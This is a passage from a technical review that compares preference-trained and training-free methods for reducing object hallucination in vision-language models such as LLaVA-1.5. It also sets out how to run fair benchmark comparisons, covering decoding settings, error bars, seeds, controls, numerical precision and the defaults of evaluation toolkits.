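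The token limit, which Compagnoni and colleagues don't state, could distort the comparison more. On COCO, raising the limit from 64 to 512 tokens added 25 points to the base model's CHAIR_S, while the stricter CHAIR-DPO version leads Woodpecker by 31 points. However, Lee tested CHAIR-DPO with greedy decoding and 512 tokens and got a CHAIR_S of 14.0, almost the same as the published 14.4, so an unusually short limit doesn't explain CHAIR-DPO's low score. Lower recall better explains part of it, since the base model can reproduce much of the gain by stopping early.

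None of these comparisons tests both preference-trained and training-free methods under several decoding rules, token limits and prompts. Mañas and colleagues vary the decoding rule and the prompt, but only for the base model. Nam and Jeong compare greedy decoding with sampling for the base model and ViPSy, but don't include a training-free method. Li and colleagues test VISTA and competing methods under three decoding rules, but don't include a preference-trained model.

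The missing combinations could matter because training can change how a model reacts to a setting. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a model without the part of OPA-DPO that teaches it to prefer an answer less when the image is damaged. With greedy decoding, this version repeated a phrase or sentence and never reached the EOS token in 15.7% of the AMBER answers, compared with 0.6% for the complete method. The token limit alone determines the length of such answers, so a limit that hardly affects the base model could have a large effect on this version.

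### Reward-guided decoding

Mañas and colleagues use preference data in a different way. Instead of changing the vision-language model, they train a second model to judge its text while it writes. Their method, multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), builds a caption as follows:

1. Sample 30 candidates for the next sentence, at temperature 1 for LLaVA-1.5.
2. Attach each candidate to the caption so far and give the result a score.
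3. Keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the kept text ends with the EOS token.

Scoring whole sentences avoids penalizing text just because it is cut off mid-word. If the method scored only finished captions, it would be ordinary best-of-30 selection.

The score combines two rewards:

s = w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec

When generating the caption, the user sets w between 0, where only the recall reward r_rec counts, and 1, where only the hallucination reward r_hal counts.

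To get r_hal, Mañas and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs came partly from the data behind LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and POVID. For the rewards r⁺ and r⁻ of the better and worse answer, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1)² + (r⁻)²

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss that DPO also uses. The other two pull the rewards towards 1 and 0, which keeps r_hal on roughly the same scale as r_rec. The reward model scored the right answer higher in 82% of held-out pairs, and in 68% of pairs from a collection it hadn't been trained on.

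The recall reward needs no new training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, a language tool extracts the nouns from the caption, and a text model checks whether each noun is close in meaning to a detected object. The reward is the number of matching nouns divided by the number of detected objects. Taken literally, this formula counts an object twice if the caption calls it by two names. The detector also makes many errors, with a precision of 63% and a recall of 56% on COCO.

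Suppose a picture shows a man, a dog, a frisbee and a backpack. One candidate sentence names only the man and the dog, with r_hal = 0.9 and r_rec = 0.5. Another names all four but adds a bench that isn't there, with r_hal = 0.5 and r_rec = 1. At w = 0.75 the scores are 0.80 and 0.63, so the cautious sentence is chosen. At w = 0.5 they are 0.70 and 0.75, so the choice switches to the fuller sentence, as it does for any w below 0.56.

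Mañas and colleagues measured all of these results themselves, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images and on AMBER. CGD is an earlier method that guides decoding with an existing model for matching images and text.

| Method | COCO CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Words | AMBER CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48.9 | 15.1 | 81.3 | 90 | 7.6 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 81.6 | 102 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 46.1 |
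| VCD | 54.2 | 15.8 | 81.7 | 103 | 9.7 | 42.8 | 51.6 |
| CGD | 37.5 | 9.5 | 80.1 | 89 | 5.1 | 24.0 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, greedy | 57.2 | 16.1 | 81.3 | 120 | 10.2 | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 3.4 | 15.9 | 52.4 |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 96 | 3.2 | 17.3 | 56.7 |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 98 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 60.8 |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 32.6 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 105 | 6.5 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
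| MRGD, w = 0 | 73.4 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 109 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

At w = 0.25, MRGD has about half the CHAIR_I of greedy decoding and slightly higher recall. Shorter captions can't explain both results, because stopping the base model's captions early couldn't raise recall. The change from greedy decoding to sampling can't explain the lower CHAIR_I either, because MRGD samples its candidates at temperature 1, which would normally raise the score.

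Beam search with 30 beams serves as a control because it also searches many candidates. It does worse than greedy decoding, so MRGD's gain must come from the rewards and not from the size of the search. However, the rewards rely on two other models that process the image, whereas VCD uses only the vision-language model itself. Mañas and colleagues also chose the number of candidates, the temperature and the interval between scores that worked best for MRGD.

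The effect of w shows how much the ranking depends on what the user wants. Lowering w from 1 to 0.25 raises AMBER's Cover by 11 points but more than doubles Hal, the share of answers that contain a hallucination. At 0.25, Hal is higher than under greedy decoding (37.7% compared with 31.8%), although a smaller share of the objects mentioned is wrong.

Mañas and colleagues quote scores for trained versions from other papers. One of these, mDPO, has the same AMBER Cover as MRGD at w = 1 (52.4) but a higher Hal score (24.5 versus 15.9). This favors reward-guided decoding, though Mañas and colleagues couldn't determine which decoding rule was used for mDPO. The table doesn't include RLAIF-V, OPA-DPO or CHAIR-DPO, so it doesn't show whether MRGD beats the best preference training.

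### Do the two approaches add up?

Mañas and colleagues point out that their method can also guide a fine-tuned model, since it needs only candidate sentences. But none of the six papers' main tables includes a training-free method applied to a preference-trained model.

In a small test, Sandhu and colleagues applied their training-free controller to a base model with and without their preference-trained adapter. The controller lowered CHAIR_S in both cases, but by less with the adapter. At a limit of 80 tokens, the reduction was 5.5 points without the adapter and 3.5 with it. At 128 tokens, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.8. With 400 images and unexplained differences between the runs, the smaller reductions could be due to chance.

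One reason to expect a smaller benefit after training is that fewer hallucinations remain to correct. In Nam and Jeong's table, OPERA removes 18% of the base model's hallucinated answers on Object HalBench, lowering its score by 9.3 points. If OPERA removed the same proportion of ViPSy's hallucinated answers, ViPSy's score would fall only from 4.0 to 3.3.

Reward-guided decoding also needs candidates that differ. Sampling hardly changed ViPSy's AMBER scores, which suggests that its sampled answers are close to its greedy ones. Thirty candidates from such a model may differ little. The recall reward could still help a cautious model if some of its candidates name the objects it usually leaves out.

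Applying contrastive decoding (VCD) to RLAIF-V could raise POPE accuracy without improving recognition, because RLAIF-V answers yes too rarely on POPE and VCD usually pushes a model towards yes. In captions, the same push might bring back objects that the training had suppressed. None of these studies tested the combination.

### Training once or paying for every answer

Preference training takes a lot of computation at the start but adds none per answer. Qiu and colleagues report about 7 hours of training for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22 hours for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Preparing the data can take longer than the training. They estimate that rating the difficulty of their 180,000 pairs takes about 41 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Training and running a separate reward model for the job would take about 282 hours.

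For CHAIR-DPO, Compagnoni and colleagues sampled two answers for each of 665,000 examples, or about 1.3 million answers in total. They discarded nearly 90% of the pairs because the two answers tied, and trained on the rest using 16 A100 GPUs. ViPSy uses only 7,000 pairs, but each one requires 16 answers from the model, 8 generated images and about 10 calls to a judge model with 72 billion parameters.

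Training-free methods add computation to every answer. VCD nearly doubles the time per answer, and SID adds less. MRGD requires much more computation because it generates 150 candidate sentences for a five-sentence caption and scores each one with every reward. Processing the candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

By these numbers, VCD adds about one answer's worth of computation to each answer, so its extra computation matches that of CHAIR-DPO's data collection after about 1.3 million answers. MRGD generates 29 extra versions of each sentence and reaches that point after about 46,000 captions. Both rough estimates ignore the computation used by training and the reward models, as well as differences in answer length. Training clearly takes less computation for a service with many users, but it may not for a researcher who wants to caption a few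 thousand images.

Decoding is more flexible than preference training. MRGD users can adjust the balance between hallucination and coverage for each caption by changing w, while CHAIR-DPO requires training a separate version of the model for each balance.

Training can also damage other abilities. Nam and Jeong included CV-Bench, a set of questions about counting, position and depth. The base LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 61.9% correctly, RLAIF-V only 42.4% and LLaVA-RLHF 27.8%, while ViPSy reached 64.4%. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 45.3%, while DA-DPO lowered it only to 59.8%. Training-free methods can do this too. VCD lowered CV-Bench accuracy to 56.0%, but a user can switch such methods off for tasks where they do harm.

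## How can a comparison be run so that its settings do not decide the result?

Researchers can run every method and the base model under each combination of settings, with the same code and images. They can then report the scores for each combination, since an average can hide a setting in which the ranking reverses. With 500 images, gaps of a few points can easily be due to chance, so the comparison also needs paired statistics, and several runs if decoding uses sampling.

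### Crossing methods with settings

Two decoding rules, two token limits and two prompts give eight combinations of settings. In a crossed design, researchers run the base model and each method under all eight. They rerun the base model themselves because a score from another paper may come from a different prompt, token limit or scoring script.

These invented CHAIR_S scores are for a base model and two methods, A and B, on 500 images with one prompt:

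| | Greedy, 64 tokens | Greedy, 512 tokens | Sampling, 64 tokens | Sampling, 512 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 48 | 26 | 56 | 37.5 |
| Method A | 14 | 46 | 22 | 52 | 33.5 |
| Method B | 18 | 40 | 20 | 46 | 31.0 |

B has the lower average and does better than A in three of the four columns. But with greedy decoding and 64 tokens, A leads by 4 points. A paper that tested only this combination would recommend A, and one that reported only averages would recommend B for every use. The table also shows that mismatched settings can make an improvement look larger. With 512 tokens, A with greedy decoding scores 10 points below the base model with sampling, but only 2 points below the base model with greedy decoding.

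With greedy decoding or ordinary sampling, researchers can test both token limits by generating captions once with a limit of 512 tokens and then cutting them at 64. This works because the limit doesn't affect the tokens before it. It doesn't work for beam search or OPERA, which can change the beginning of a caption after generating more of it.

### How large a difference has to be

A caption either contains a hallucination or doesn't, so CHAIR_S is a proportion p measured on n images. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of images to another, follows from a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with every score:

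SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a CHAIR_S of 50% on 500 images, the standard error is 2.24 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(2.24² + 2.24²), or 3.2 points. Their scores must differ by 1.96 times this amount, about 6 points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Using the same images for both methods narrows this margin, because images that are difficult for one method are often difficult for the other. Let b be the number of images for which only A's caption has a hallucination, and c the number for which only B's does. The standard error of the difference is then approximately

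SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the invented table, with greedy decoding and a 512-token limit, 230 of A's captions and 200 of B's contain hallucinations. Suppose that 65 images have a hallucination only in A's caption (b) and 35 only in B's (c). B then leads by 6 points, with a margin of plus or minus 3.9. If the same scores came from separate sets of images, the margin would be 6.1 and the lead could be due to chance. Pairing also helps to check the reversal at 64 tokens. If 15 images have a hallucination only in A's caption and 35 only in B's, A leads by 4 points, with a margin of 2.7.

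Detecting a much smaller gap requires more images. If A and B again disagreed on 20% of the images, the test would need about 3,900 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, according to Miller's formula for planning a test.

The formula doesn't work for CHAIR_I, because one caption contains several object mentions and their errors are related. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole images, a procedure called a paired bootstrap:

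1. Draw 500 images at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute every method's score on this draw, and the differences between the scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, as Lee does.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The same procedure suits POPE, which asks several questions about each image. Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for shared passages and 0.44 when ignoring them.

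A large grid also produces false discoveries. If 20 independent comparisons involve equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 95% level. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. They can also use the approach in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which tests all the methods together before comparing pairs.

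### Why sampled runs need several seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. When a model generates captions by sampling, a new seed gives new captions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, warns that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose image i has a probability x_i of getting a caption with a hallucination. If the model writes K captions per image, the variance of its average score is

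Var = [Var(x) + E(x(1 − x)) / K] / n

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of images and the second from the random draws, so only the second shrinks with more seeds. Miller gives an example in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 500 images, the standard error would then be 2.2 points with one caption per image and 1.5 with five, and no number of captions would bring it below 1.3. Researchers must average the captions of each image before computing this error, since five captions of one image are not five independent tests.

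Seeds matter even more in a paired comparison, because the images' difficulty partly cancels out but the random draws don't. If the two methods' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, a test on 500 images has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.1 points with one caption per image from each method. With five captions the gap can be as small as 4.9 points, and with ten, 4.3. (Miller's own calculation uses 1/9 for the variance that remains after pairing, but the formula gives 1/12, which these figures use.)

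Greedy decoding needs no seeds, but its score isn't more precise as a result. If a model would answer a true/false question correctly 60% of the time under sampling, it gets a full point under greedy decoding, while at 40% it gets nothing. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the variance between questions. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A better reason to include greedy decoding in a comparison is that users could choose it instead of the new method.

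### Controls and what they rule out

Matching settings ensures that a difference in scores comes from the method, but not that the method works as its developers say. Each control below reproduces one simpler possible cause of a gain. If the method beats the control by more than chance, that cause doesn't explain the whole gain.

| Control | Simpler explanation | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | The method only makes sampling less random | Decode the base model greedily with the same prompt and limit |
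| Plausibility constraint alone | Dropping improbable tokens causes the gain | Sample with the method's threshold but no subtraction |
| Constant shift towards yes | A different threshold for saying yes would do as well | Add one number to the score of yes for every question |
| Random perturbation | Any disturbance of that size would do as well | Replace the method's changes to the scores with noise |
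| Equal recall | The model only names fewer objects | Stop the base model earlier until its recall matches |
| Base model against itself | The gap appears even when nothing has changed | Compare two runs of the base model with different seeds |

A comparison should report the yes ratio with every yes/no accuracy, because the ratio shows when a constant shift toward yes or no could explain the gain. VCD fails several of these controls on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while RLAIF-V's captions still score clearly better on hallucination at equal recall.

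Not every control fits every method. The plausibility constraint has no effect under greedy decoding, and random perturbation makes sense only for methods that change token scores. The equal-recall control takes little compute under greedy decoding, because one set of captions gives the result for every stopping point. Lee notes that each stopping point needs its own run under other decoding rules.

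The noise must be similar in size to the changes the method makes. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* recorded about 1.68 million values from VCD runs, drew noise with the same mean and spread, and averaged the scores over three seeds.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in how language models behave, includes a check, adopted from earlier work by Kaplan, that compares a model with itself. Any gap it finds is noise, so if a test often finds a significant gap, its error bars are too small. The paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

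### Tuning on separate images

Most training-free methods have parameters, such as the strength of the subtraction. Researchers who try several values on the test images and report the best one are partly selecting for luck. If six values were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of six scores on 500 images would be about 2.8 points too high. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all six runs use the same images, so their errors are related.

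Lee tuned on one half of the images and tested on the other, so the settings were not chosen using the test images. For the method that restores missing objects, Lee also set a criterion for success before generating any captions for the test half.

A control's settings also need to be chosen on data that isn't used for the final score. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* found its best constant shift by trying many values on the same 9,000 questions it used to measure final accuracy. This favors the control only slightly, because tuning a single number can't overfit much to 9,000 questions. Lee chose the equivalent constant on one half of the images and applied it to the other.

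### One setting for all or the best for each?

Giving every method the same settings isolates the method's effect, but the chosen settings may suit one method better than another. Reward-guided decoding, for example, needs sampling to produce different candidates, so requiring greedy decoding would exclude it. Letting each method use its best settings is closer to what a user would do, but a method with five adjustable parameters then has more chances to improve than a base model whose settings nobody tuned.

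Researchers can combine the two approaches by separating settings that define the task from settings that belong to the method. The prompt and token limit define the task because they specify how much text the user wants, so they should be the same for all methods in a comparison. If researchers instead chose each method's token limit to minimize CHAIR_S, they would choose 64 tokens for all three rows of the invented table, and readers would learn little about full descriptions.

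Each method can use its own decoding rule, temperature and parameters such as subtraction strength, as long as researchers tune them on separate images and give every method, including the base model, the same number of attempts. They should also require a minimum recall, because tuning otherwise favors settings that make the model name few objects. In the invented example, the base model and both methods do best with greedy decoding at both 64 and 512 tokens. With that setting, A leads at 64 tokens and B at 512, so the choice between them depends on how long a description the user needs.

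The crossed table is still useful after tuning because it shows whether a method leads only within a narrow range of settings. If a method leads both under common settings and after equal tuning, its lead doesn't depend on which of these two approaches is used.

### Batch size and numerical precision

Greedy decoding can give different captions even with identical settings. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more images at once. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks,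 and the rest of the caption then follows from that token.

Lee captioned the same 500 COCO images with the base LLaVA-1.5-7B in batches of 32 and of 16. The captions differed for 65 images, and CHAIR_S moved from 47.2 to 48.4. The trained models' gains in CHAIR_I at equal recall barely changed, but the interval for CSR's gain went from [−0.03, 2.75] to [0.16, 2.82], so the gain was statistically significant with only one of the two batch sizes. The two intervals support nearly the same view of CSR, which is a good reason to report the whole interval instead of only whether the gain is significant.

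The number format can also change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran text-only language models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49 and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of the answers to a set of math problems switched between right and wrong. Switches in opposite directions can cancel out, so total accuracy may hardly change.

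Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations, varying the type and number of processors and the batch size. In the 16-bit format BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, on one math benchmark, and 9 points for a reasoning model on a harder benchmark. With the 32-bit format FP32, both standard deviations were practically zero. The researchers recommend either a single greedy run in FP32 or several sampled runs with error bars. Vision-language models that write long reasoning may be similarly unstable, but these tests didn't include any.

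For captions, a practical minimum is to use the same number format, processor type and batch size for every method. Rerunning the base model with another batch size shows how large a gap rounding alone can cause.

### What evaluation toolkits do by default

Evaluation toolkits run many models on many benchmarks with shared code, which makes it easier to match settings, but their defaults still differ. One toolkit, lmms-eval, stores the settings with each benchmark. For the yes/no benchmark MME, the example in lmms-eval's *Task Configuration* specifies temperature 0, no sampling and a limit of 16 tokens. The prompt ends with a request for a single word or phrase, but for Qwen-VL it ends with "Answer:", so two models tested with the same defaults can get different prompts.

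According to lmms-eval's *User Guide*, a tester can override the generation settings for all benchmarks at once and save every individual answer. Paired statistics require these individual answers. The tool's default batch size is 1, and its developers recommend keeping it for final runs because LLaVA's scores change with batch size.

VLMEvalKit, another toolkit, attaches the settings to the model instead. In VLMEvalKit's *Config System*, the preset for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o uses temperature 0 and high image detail. EvalScope, which can run VLMEvalKit's tests, also defaults to temperature 0 for models it calls through a provider's API. Greedy decoding, or something close to it, is a common default in these toolkits, although many papers on training-free methods use sampling.

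By default, VLMEvalKit gives all models the same prompt on a benchmark, and its developers say they don't aim to reproduce the exact scores in benchmark papers. They also recommend version 4.37.0 of the Transformers software library for LLaVA and at least version 5.2.0 for Qwen3.5, so a tester who follows this advice can't run both models with identical software.

Image size is another setting that papers rarely discuss. VLMEvalKit's preset limits on image size for Qwen models differ from those in Qwen's official demo, which allows up to about a million pixels. With these models, a smaller image produces fewer image tokens and may make small objects harder to recognize.

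Reasoning models need further checks. By default, lmms-eval removes the marked reasoning before scoring, while VLMEvalKit does so only if the tester turns that option on. If the reasoning stayed in, CHAIR could count an object as hallucinated even though the model mentioned it and then ruled it out. A limit of 16 tokens would also cut off most reasoning before the model reached an answer.

### When a commercial model hides its settings

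Testers can't run the full design on most commercial models. They can choose the prompt and usually the token limit, but some reasoning models don't accept a temperature. Testers can't set these models to greedy decoding, so the fairest comparison uses the provider's default sampling and several runs per image. A token limit may also count hidden reasoning, so two models with the same limit can have very different amounts of room for the caption. In that case, testers should check how many answers the limit cut off.

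Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Providers process requests from many users together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the changing batches lead to different rounding. Software can make the result independent of the batch, but only the provider can install it. Evaluators can still measure the remaining variation by repeating runs at temperature 0.

Testers also generally can't use contrastive decoding or bias the EOS token through commercial interfaces, because both methods need token scores at every step and these interfaces generally don't provide them in full. A tester can approximate equal recall by asking for shorter descriptions, though the prompt may change more than the length. Because providers can change the accepted settings and the defaults with a new version, the tester should record the exact model version, the date and every setting sent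 with the request.
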